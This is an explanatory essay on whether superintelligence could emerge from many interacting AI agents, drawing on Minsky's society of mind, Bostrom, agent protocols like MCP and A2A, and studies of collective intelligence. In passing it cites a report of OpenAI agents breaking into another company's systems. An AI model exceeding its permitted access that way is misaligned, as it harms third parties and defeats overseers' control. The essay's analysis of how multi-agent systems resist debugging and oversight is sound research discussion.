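# Superintelligence from many interacting AI agents, and why it would be hard to debug

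## What AI agents are and what the claim says

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that AI safety research has mostly considered a single powerful system. A hypothetical alternative is a group of many AI agents, none of them superintelligent, that build on one another's work until together they can do what no person or human organisation can. The idea usually comes with a warning that people would find such a group harder to understand and repair than one model. A precursor is Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", the theory that a mind consists of many simple processes, none of which is intelligent alone. Minsky was writing about minds in general, but the question is now practical because companies run large numbers of AI agents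 and connect them to each other.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns to predict what comes next, one fragment at a time. They then train it further to follow instructions and to work through problems in writing before it answers. On its own it only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a web page or look into a company's files. It keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies the earlier text again, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its "context window"). *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how people usually work around these limits by copying material by hand from one browser tab to another, which is slow and risks leaving out something important.

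An agent is a model together with the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The software, which engineers often call a scaffold, runs a loop:

1. It gives the model a goal and a list of available tools.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request in a fixed format, for example to run the search tool on the words "annual results".
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
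4. The model receives the longer text and produces its next request.

The loop stops when the model gives its final answer or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. If the job is too long for the context window, the agent can save notes to a file and read them back later.

Two agents that run on the same model can therefore have quite different abilities. One may have a program for running code and the other only a search engine. Tomašev and colleagues add that a scaffold that suits one field often makes the agent worse at other things, so agents gradually become specialists. Agents also differ because the most capable models cost too much for most everyday tasks, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. On this account, agents end up with different strengths, which gives them a reason to work together.

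### How agents connect

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another through messages, shared files or a shared environment. The term is decades older than language models. In the older systems, programmers fixed the format of every message. Agents that run on language models can write to each other in ordinary prose. This lets them handle requests that no programmer foresaw, but it also makes their exchanges harder to predict.

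The simplest arrangement has an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. Those agents don't need to know about each other. Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge. An agent that lacks a skill then sends a message to one that has it. In a market, an agent announces a task, others offer to do it at a price, and the two sides make a contract. No agent needs a view of the whole market, because prices carry much of the information. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with the way human traders pool what they know in financial markets. Agents can also cooperate without messaging each other, by reading and changing the same files and acting on what they find there, much as ants follow trails left by other ants.

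Real systems mix these forms. For instance, an orchestrator's workers may share a folder. This matters when something goes wrong, because an orchestrator receives all the results in one place, while a shared folder may hold only a changed file, with no message explaining the change.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the orchestrated form with a financial report, to which we have added invented figures. A user asks how a company did this year. Agent A, the orchestrator, first has agent B search for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the key figures: revenue rose from $400 million to $500 million, and net income from $40 million to $45 million. Agent D, which can run code, calculates that revenue grew by 25% and profit by 12.5%, and that the profit margin fell from 10% to 9%. Agent A then writes in its summary that sales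 are growing fast, but the company keeps less of each dollar it takes in.

None of the four could have produced that report alone, since B cannot calculate, D cannot find a filing, and A can do neither. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group has a capability which no member holds. This is true but modest, because what each agent lacks is mostly a tool. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter could do the same jobs one after another, and such agents are now common. The example explains how a group divides work, but only a comparison with a single well-equipped agent can show whether the division achieves anything that agent could not.

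### The standards that join them

Connecting agents to data used to take more work because, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains, every new source needed its own custom connection. Ten AI applications and twenty data sources could thus require two hundred connectors. With a common standard, each of the thirty needs to support only that standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is such a standard. A developer puts a database or a tool behind an MCP "server", and any AI application that acts as an MCP "client" can then use it. In July 2026, the project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

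MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) handles communication between independent agents (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025, and both standards now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. According to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks without a human arranging each handover. Since March 2026, cards can carry a cryptographic signature, which lets an agent check another agent's identity. On Huawei's devices, the built-in assistant Celia uses A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside other apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A to purchases, where a shopper's agent deals with a merchant's agent.

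Neither standard makes any single agent more capable, but Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. They argue that the network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult. If connecting them comes to take almost no effort, the network could grow dense faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. The download figures are good evidence that developers are connecting AI to tools on a huge scale, but they don't measure how often agents from different companies give each other work.

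At the end of 2026, large firms use agents far more than small ones, and mostly under human direction. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The most common uses were IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The models inside the agents are also changing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development, and reports fast gains that are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic is an extreme case. By August 2026, agents directed by its employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to *How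 employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Many of these agents write tests, check code and maintain infrastructure, and the ratio excludes agents that run entirely by themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. People are now the bottleneck at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions there come from agents waiting for a human. Elsewhere the change is less dramatic. Interviewees at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising work around AI.

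### The claim in four premises

The claim about superintelligence joins four statements, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones:

1. A group of agents can outperform its best member.
2. The gain can grow until the group is superhuman across general tasks.
3. This can happen without anyone designing it.
4. The result is harder to understand and correct than a single model.

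Each can hold while the next one fails.

That groups can outperform their best member is the easiest of these to believe, because human groups sometimes do it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a research institution that takes on problems too broad for any one scholar. The comparison has to be with the best member, because a group could beat the average just by always adopting its strongest member's answer. But a group can outperform its best member and still be far from superintelligent, since the gains from adding members may level off early. Suppose several agents proofread a text, and each catches 60% of the errors, independently of the others. Two of them together catch 84%, three about 94%, and five about 99%, so a sixth would find almost nothing new. If the agents tend to miss the same errors, extra readers help even less.

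The gain continues only if a larger group keeps finding things to do that a smaller one could not, in many fields and not only in proofreading. Tomašev and colleagues give some reasons to expect this. Agents can exchange information very quickly. They may be copies of one model, which reduces conflicts between their goals. A coordinating agent can in principle deal with every member directly, whereas a large company needs layers of managers. Tomašev and colleagues tentatively infer that collective intelligence "may scale" with the number of agents and how densely they are connected, given enough computing power. Their main argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. A superhuman group would have to be far more capable than that.

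The premise about design is that, if such a group is possible, it could arise without a company building it on purpose, listing its members and testing it before release. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "patchwork AGI" for general intelligence that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They think it could come slowly, as skills accumulate in the network, or suddenly, when a better orchestrator arrives, and that people might not recognise it at once. "Without anyone designing it" here means that nobody would have planned the ability of the whole network, although people would have designed every agent and every protocol, and somebody may well have written the orchestrator.

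The financial report shows why a group of agents can be hard to correct. Say agent C takes last year's revenue from the wrong column and passes on $480 million instead of $400 million. Agent D computes growth of about 4%, which is correct for the numbers it received. Agent A then writes a fluent account of a company whose sales have stalled. The report is wrong even though three of the four agents did their work properly. With four agents, a person can read the messages and find the mistake in a few minutes. With thousands of agents that also edit shared files and hire one another, the search may be hopeless. Tomašev and colleagues expect collective behaviour that cannot be predicted from the properties of the individual agents, and a "problem of many hands" when someone tries to establish who was responsible.

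There is a serious argument that a group of agents would be easier to debug than a single model. The messages between C, D and A are in plain language and numbers, whereas the computation inside a single model consists of billions of numerical operations that nobody can read directly. A group that formed by accident and became very capable might therefore still leave a better record of its work than one enormous model would. The first three premises would then be true and the last one false. The reverse is also possible, because a group can be hard to debug without being clever. For example, an engineer can already waste an afternoon trying to debug four agents that write mediocre financial reports.

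## Minsky's society of mind and its use in AI today

The theory in Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* grew out of work on a robot that he, the mathematician Seymour Papert and their students built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1960s. The robot used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures of children's blocks. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, recounts that this took hundreds of small programs, and that no single method worked well on its own. For instance, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape from the camera image alone, and also needed to know what kinds of object were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert came to believe that intelligence needs many different processes that make up for one another's weaknesses. The usual view in AI at the time was that a problem-solving program should be "a single personality",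 as the AI pioneer Allen Newell put it, exploring a problem step by step.

### Minds from mindless parts

Minsky called these processes agents, but they are far smaller than AI agents. According to the book's *Prologue*, each one does some simple thing "that needs no mind or thought at all". Singh compares them to the subroutines of a computer program. A group of agents that together do something more complicated is an "agency".

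Minsky's main example, in the section *The World of Blocks*, is a child who builds a tower. An agent called Builder is in control, but it can't build anything by itself, so it calls on another agent, Add, to put one more block on top. Even that is too much for one agent, so Add depends on others that see, find, grasp and move. These agents have to coordinate closely. If Find chose a block that was holding up the tower, and Grasp took hold of it, the tower would fall.

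Minsky insists on checking at every step that none of the agents is intelligent, and on replacing any agent that has to do something complicated with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory would resemble a nineteenth-century chess machine that worked because a man was hiding inside. Builder's ability to build towers lies in how its parts connect. Each part is only a switch that turns other switches on and off, and none can build a tower by itself. Minsky compares this with a car's steering wheel. A driver can treat the wheel as the thing that turns the car, but when the steering fails, someone has to look at the wheel as one part connected to a shaft, a gear and a rod.

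In this theory, memory works by switching agents back on. When a person solves a problem, a "K-line" (short for "knowledge-line") attaches itself to the agents that were active at the time. Activating it later puts the mind into a similar state. In *K-Lines*, Minsky borrows an illustration from Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT. Before repairing a bicycle, you smear your hands with red paint, which leaves red marks on every tool you use. The next time a bicycle breaks, you take out all the red tools. Minsky admits that a wrench you tried would be red even if it didn't fit, so real K-lines would need a cleverer policy.

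A mind also has to get better at using what it already has. Minsky illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. Young children who watch someone pour water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one tend to think there is now more water, while older children know the amount is the same. In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) explains the difference with three agents and two managers. Tall responds to a higher water level with "more", Thin responds to a narrower glass with "less", and Confined keeps track of whether any water came in or got out. In the older child, a manager called Appearance passes on the answer of Tall or Thin, but gives no answer if they conflict. Another manager, History, then uses Confined's answer, which is correct. Papert's principle is that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new managers like these, and not simply from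 new skills.

Minsky adds that the choice of groups is critical, and that putting Tall and Confined together would only make things worse. If they shared a manager that followed the same rule, it would give no answer whenever water was poured into a thinner glass, because Tall's "more" conflicts with Confined's "the same". That would leave Thin to answer "less", and the child would be wrong even though every agent worked exactly as before.

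Minsky wrote in the *Prologue* that mindless agents lead to true intelligence when we join them "in certain very special ways". A million agents in the wrong arrangement may be no cleverer than three, so the theory doesn't support the idea that numbers alone are enough for intelligence.

### Why the theory is hard to test

The blog post *Minsky Society of Mind at 40* (dyb, 2026) points out that Minsky's book contains no experiments, equations or data. The reviewers who discussed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991 read it as philosophy. A theory that explains the mind by many different mechanisms can also fit almost any finding. If psychologists showed that memory does not use K-lines, a defender could replace them with another mechanism and keep the rest of the theory.

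According to Horgan, in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Minsky thought that one way to show a theory of mind to be true was to build a machine based on it. His own theory has mostly not been tested this way. Singh, who admired it and worked with Minsky, found that few people had tried to implement much of it, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments and left many details for others to fill in. Some parts of it were used in working programs. One AI method, which came directly from K-lines, tackles a new problem by replaying the whole search that solved an old one, including the dead ends. By contrast, Newell's rival theory, Soar, in which Newell sought the smallest set of basic mechanisms that could support a mind, went through a series of implementations.

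dyb thinks Minsky was right that intelligence is modular but wrong about what the modules are, since today's systems learn from data rather than relying on hand-built parts like K-lines. This seems fair, though modularity is also the vaguest idea in the book, and so the hardest to prove wrong.

### What carries over to AI agents

Minsky wanted to explain where intelligence comes from, so he required that no part of a mind be intelligent itself. An AI agent breaks this rule. If a language model replaced Builder, the explanation would rely on a part that is already intelligent, like the man hidden inside the chess machine. A group of such agents therefore can't answer Minsky's question. The question about superintelligence is whether parts that are already capable can form something much more capable, and Minsky's theory could be entirely true without settling it.

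Minsky's agents and AI agents also communicate differently. Minsky and Papert thought that most mental agents were too simple to understand one another's languages. Each does very few things, so two agents with different jobs have little in common to translate. In their theory, agents mostly switch each other on, or hold linked descriptions of the same object, so that a change in one description updates the others without any message. AI agents can explain themselves to each other in English. They may also work for different people, as when a shopper's agent bargains with a merchant's, whereas Minsky's agents all belong to one mind even when they conflict.

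Singh warned against picturing Minsky's societies as human communities, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialists. AI agents are less general-purpose than people but more so than Minsky's agents, and the more capable ones are closer to people. *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) is about a group of OpenAI's agents that broke into another company's systems. Ananthaswamy opens the article with Minsky's definition but says explicitly that the two cases are not the same.

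Of Minsky's ideas, those about management apply best to today's AI agents. In his account, when two mental agents disagree, a good manager treats the conflict as a sign that it needs another point of view, rather than averaging their answers. Likewise, if one AI agent reports that a company's revenue grew by 25% and another reports 4%, the orchestrator should have the filing checked rather than report the average of 14.5%. Minsky also proposed a "B-brain", a part of the mind that watches the rest for unproductive habits such as repeating the same steps. Engineers can add a monitor that does the same for a group of AI agents.

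### Societies of models that talk

In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), Zhuge, Liu and colleagues applied Minsky's phrase to groups of language models and image models that question one another in English. They called a session of several rounds a "mindstorm". The shared language made it easy to add a member or replace one with a better model, and let people follow the discussion. Zhuge and colleagues imagined that such societies might one day have billions of members, some of them human.

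Zhuge and colleagues experimented with societies of up to 129 members, and the results support Minsky's condition more than they support sheer size. In one test, three image models answered questions about a picture while a language model kept asking follow-up questions. Another language model, the leader, then read a summary and chose the final answer. This "monarchy" was right 67.4% of the time, against 60.3% for the best single system in the comparison, and accuracy rose gradually as the number of image models went from one to three. A "democracy", in which the members voted, did worse. The researchers suspected that the image models understood language too poorly to vote well. But voting worked better than letting an editor decide when the task was to find a moment in a long video and each of four debaters had received a different part of a written narration.

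More discussion did not always help either. In a test on generating 3D models, the results stopped improving after two rounds. The society of 129 had 26 "artists", each consisting of three language models, and 50 "critics" with different professions who voted on descriptions for an image generator. Zhuge and colleagues found the pictures more artistic, but they tried only a few prompts and did not measure the effect. All of these models are now obsolete. The groups also called models many more times than a single system would, so some of their advantage may have come from extra computation.

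### Arguments inside a single model

Researchers have also applied Minsky's idea to single models. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this reasoning resembles a conversation between people with different views. They call it a "society of thought", although a single model writes all of the text.

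To test the idea, Kim and colleagues collected answers to 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other areas. They compared two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models of the same families. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked four behaviours in each text: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. Its marks agreed fairly well with those of a human rater. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile views. The comparison controlled for the length of the text, so longer working does not explain the gap. Model size does not explain it either, since ordinary models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters rarely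 showed these behaviours. DeepSeek-R1 showed them more often on harder problems.

The judge then counted the "perspectives" in each text and gave each of them a personality and a field of expertise. In DeepSeek-R1's work on a chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. When the task was to rewrite a sentence, it found seven in DeepSeek-R1's text and one in the ordinary model's. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 debates between people with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the actual numbers (0.86, where 1 would be a perfect ranking), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates between two people and 69% in debates between four. This shows that the judge can separate speakers when there are several, but not that a text by one author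 contains several speakers, since a person working alone may also write "wait, that can't be right" in the margin of a calculation.

The causal tests are more informative. Kim and colleagues took a small model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and split its internal activity into 32,768 patterns, or "features". They chose one that is active on words like "Oh!" when a speaker in a conversation is surprised or realises something. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target (for example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). Over 1,024 problems, this raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening the feature lowered it to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model also objected to its own reasoning, checked its work and returned to earlier steps more often.

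This is good evidence that something connected with conversational surprise helps a small model with arithmetic puzzles, but weaker evidence that conversation in general helps. When Kim and colleagues strengthened random conversational features, accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than with random features of other kinds, far less than the gain of almost 28 points from the feature they had picked. Perhaps "Oh!" mainly prompts the model to look again. But in their statistical analysis, habits such as checking and setting subgoals account for only a little over a fifth of the gain, and the rest is a direct effect that isn't broken down further.

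Kim and colleagues also trained small models by rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and shift perspective without being rewarded for it. Models that had first practised on texts written as conversations improved faster than models that had practised on monologues, especially early in training. Argument therefore seems to be a useful habit that models can develop through training, though they did not have to invent it, because they had already learned from a great deal of human writing, which is full of people disagreeing. These experiments can be described without calling the models alive, although Clark (2026), in *Import AI 444*, concludes that language models "are becoming alive", in the sense that they must simulate other perspectives to solve hard problems.

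### Will the next intelligence explosion be social?

Two of the researchers behind that study, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, have since built a larger argument on it with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton. An "intelligence explosion" usually means one machine improving itself until it far surpasses people. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls this picture "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier explosions came from new forms of society rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size. Language let people accumulate knowledge that no individual had to work out again, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did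 for the economy, and say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

They expect AI to continue this series. Agents can already copy themselves, give the copies parts of a task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents in a society whose intelligence grows "like a city". They also want safety to depend on institutions with defined roles, like those in a court, as well as on each agent's training.

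The scribe is a good example of how a system can do more than any of its members understands. But the history lists only successes. Many societies with language and writing still made terrible decisions, and some collapsed. The evidence from reasoning models is also weaker than Evans and colleagues suggest. They write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy of models like DeepSeek-R1, but the experiment that strengthened a feature used a much smaller imitation of that model and a number game. For the large models, the link between conversation and accuracy rests on statistical analysis of their texts.

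The argument also has a tension. If a society of thought can exist inside one model, a single enormous model could contain a very large society. Intelligence could then be social in their sense and still end up in one machine owned by one company, which is more or less the picture they reject.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans's work, objects to the analogy with human society. Holme agrees that people can do things together that none could do alone, but points out that groups can also make themselves stupid. Academic science, for example, gets diminishing returns on what it invests. Holme wonders whether collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now roughly cancel out. If so, AI agents that learned from us would run into the same "wall of stupidity".

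Holme offers the wall only as a possibility, and the example from science doesn't establish it. With diminishing returns, each additional researcher adds less, but total progress can still be steady. The broader objection is stronger, because anyone who uses human history to predict what groups of agents will do has to include the failures. A similar kind of failure has already occurred in AI. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models that talked to each other politely went along with a misleading first claim and spread the error instead of correcting it.

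Holme would prefer to drop analogies with human society, but admits to having just used one. AI is now modelled on people, but companies may optimise it until the resemblance disappears. Holme also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with an interest in them, and Evans and the two colleagues who co-wrote the essay all belong to a research team at Google. Evans and colleagues don't claim that a crowd of agents will automatically be wise. They note that AI developers have used almost none of the research on how team size, hierarchy and disagreement affect human groups, and they say the outcome depends on building the right institutions. This condition is close to Minsky's "certain very special ways", which neither he nor Evans and colleagues explain in much detail.

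### One system or many

If one model can produce a debate, it becomes less clear what counts as a group. Conversely, Ananthaswamy describes how researchers from Canada and Germany showed that a group of simple agents, such as bees, following simple rules is mathematically equivalent to one larger agent that interacts with several environments in parallel. Such a swarm can be called one learner or many, depending on which description is more useful.

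For AI agents, there are still practical differences between reasoning alone and delegating to another agent. Suppose a model working on a chemistry problem needs to check a reaction. If it does this within its own reasoning, the whole argument stays in one text, but the model has already read everything that came before, including any mistake. If it instead starts a copy of itself and sends it only the reaction, the copy may judge more independently because it hasn't seen the earlier reasoning, and it can work at the same time as the original. But the copy can also misunderstand the request, or use a tool that the original never learns about, and there are two records to read. Evans and colleagues imagine agents that move freely between these arrangements, so that one voice in an internal debate starts its own group of agents when it gets stuck. An engineer might then find that the number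 of agents involved changes from minute to minute.

If a reasoning model already gets much of the benefit of a debate by arguing with itself, several copies that only argue with each other may add little. A group is more likely to help if its agents have different information, tools or training, or if they can divide up work that is too large for one of them.

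## When a group counts as a superintelligence

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a group of many smaller intellects counts as a collective superintelligence if its overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. The book also describes two other forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, just as people can do things that other animals can't.

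*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, says that a collective is especially good at tasks that split into parts, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. But adding members often helps less than adding speed. A person who thought and worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one person would. A group's main advantage over a single fast mind may be that its members know different things.

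In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) doubted that speed was enough for superintelligence, and asked whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. A million dogs might not arrive at one either, so large numbers may not be enough. Vinge thought a mind of a higher kind would probably be a society of mind in Minsky's sense, though with "some very competent components".

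Vinge also gave an early version of the idea that a group could become superintelligent without anyone planning it. The essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which is that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Vinge believed that the computer systems of 1993 would already collapse under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an online discussion network where administrators helped each other.

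"Waking up" implies that the network becomes a single mind, not just that it performs well. Bostrom says the internet could be the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence", or it could come to house a "unified super-intellect", which he calls the seemingly more fanciful idea. The difference is one of degree. Scientists in the same field are loosely integrated, since they read one another's papers but each decides what to study. Agents that shared all their memories and changed their plans together would be much closer to one mind.

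Bostrom thinks that each form suits different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others. For example, a collective superintelligence that was very good at AI research might design a single model that was superintelligent by itself.

### How copies differ from colleagues

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo considers a group of AIs that may all start as copies of one system. Each member is generally intelligent, unlike the members of a patchwork AGI. Ngo expects such groups because anyone who trains a capable system has a strong incentive to copy it to get more work done.

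A company that needs another expert has to find or train one, whereas a copy of an AI agent has all the original's skills from the start. Copies may also share memories and goals, and they could reorganise themselves to improve the flow of information.

Ngo recognizes that a single large system can have advantages over a group. When developers train a single system as a whole, its parts come to fit together closely. Ngo suggests that, for the same reason, a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A group is also harder to retrain, because it is hard to tell which member deserves credit for a result. If one agent disrupts the others as it starts to learn a new skill, the group's performance falls, and the agent may learn to stop trying.

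Copies are also more likely than human colleagues to miss the same errors, which makes their second opinions less useful.

### Four tests, from easy to hard

The lowest threshold is the best-member test, which a group passes if it does better than its best member working alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write this as:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, *I*) > max fᵢ(x)

Here x is the task, fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone, *I* is the way the agents interact, and g is what the group produces. The right-hand side is the best individual result. Li and colleagues also require that nobody has set up a hierarchy or protocol in advance. That condition suits their study of a social network for AI agents, which failed the test. Bostrom's definition doesn't include it, so a group with an orchestrator can qualify under his definition.

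A group can outscore every one of its members on a set of questions without doing better than its best member on any single question. Suppose a historian, a chemist and a lawyer take a quiz with 30 questions from each of their fields, and each can answer only their own. If they pass every question to the right person, they score 90, while each would score only 30 alone. But on each question, the group only matches the person who knew the answer. To beat its best member on one question, a group has to produce an answer that no member could have produced alone.

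A group can also pass the test just by using more computation. The equal-compute test is therefore whether it does better than one agent with the same total computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, distinguishes three ways to spend extra computation on a problem:

- More samples: the model answers several times separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote picks the final answer.
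- More thinking: a single line of reasoning continues for longer.
- More agents: at least one line of reasoning can read what another has written.

Only the last of these involves a group that communicates, and communication uses many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each agent reads the others' latest messages in every round after the first. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. If five agents debate for two rounds, and their answers are as long as the original question, r is one half and the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. A fair comparison is with one model that answers 20 times and takes a vote, rather than with one that answers once.

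Computation can also mean money, time or calls to outside tools, and no experiment can equalise everything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that researchers choose in advance which resources to match. They can then credit a group with a gain if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of those resources, and rule out a gain from working together if a baseline that used no more did just as well. The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In one experiment, five debating agents scored about 4 points higher than a single answer, but 3 points lower than a simple vote over their answers from before the debate.

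There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages a group's members write from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. For example, if one agent condenses a 200-page company filing into one page, another agent can't learn more about the company's profits from that page than from the whole filing.

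The theorem describes an ideal reader, though. Real models miss things in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-organised group can then recover what a single agent overlooks. The argument also assumes that one agent could have seen everything, which isn't true if several companies each have an agent with access to their own confidential files.

A group can fail the equal-compute test and still be superintelligent. Failing would mean that its ability came from the amount of computation, and that one agent could in principle have used that computation equally well. In practice, the single agent might need many years to do, one step at a time, what a million agents do in a day.

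Bostrom's definition is much stricter than either of these tests, because "any current cognitive system" includes companies, universities and whole fields of science. A group that beats the best engineer must also beat the best engineering firm by a wide margin, and it must show this kind of advantage across many very general domains. A thousand agents that designed better bridges than any firm, but could do nothing else, would not be a superintelligence.

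### Measuring the general ability of human groups

Breadth is the hardest of these requirements to test, because it requires a measure of a group's general ability. Psychologists have long known that a person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and that a single statistical factor, "general intelligence", accounts for much of this pattern. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) looked for a similar factor in 192 groups of two to five people, with 699 participants in all.

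In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others (an average correlation of 0.28). One factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next for only 18%. A group's c score also predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), but its members' average and highest intelligence scores did not. The second study, with 152 groups and a wider range of tasks, gave similar results.

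Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. If this is right, how a group works together matters more than how clever its members are.

Other researchers have disputed much of this. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six earlier samples and found that the general factor explained little of the performance on many tasks. They suspected that low-effort participants had inflated the correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation, but agreed that the field needed better measures. Rowe, Hattie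 and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, studied 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the data better than one. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which members' IQ scores explained about 80% of the differences between groups, which would leave little for c to explain.

A failed replication by Barlow and Dennis is especially relevant to AI agents, which mostly communicate in writing. They found no dominant factor in groups of people who communicated by text, according to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025). Their tasks included brainstorming, choosing between alternatives and negotiating (LSE Business Review, *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, 2017).

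The strongest support for c comes from 22 studies of 1,356 groups by Woolley's own network of researchers, in which c explained an average of 44% of the variation. Rowe and colleagues point out that this analysis left out other teams' studies, most of which disagreed. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of 857 groups, found that c predicted performance on other group tasks only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.26. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now favour a more complicated model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Some groups are probably better than others at a range of tasks, but it is much less clear that this is one general ability, or that it is separate from the members' abilities.

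Even if c is real, it can't show that a group is superintelligent. It only measures how groups perform relative to each other, so the group with the highest score may still do worse than its best member would alone. Researchers could apply the method to AI by giving the same team of agents many kinds of task, but they would also need scores from the best single agents and human organisations for comparison.

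### Four hard cases

Suppose a million copies of one model each work on a different mathematical problem without seeing the others' work. Li and colleagues treat agents that never read each other's output as equivalent to the same number of independent agents, and on any one problem the million copies are no better than one. Together, though, they could solve all the problems by a deadline that no single copy could meet. Their total output might exceed that of all the world's mathematics departments. But Bostrom's collectives consist of intellects that interact, so it seems better to call this group a very large supply of ordinary intelligence than a superintelligence. That would change if the copies began to build on each other's theorems.

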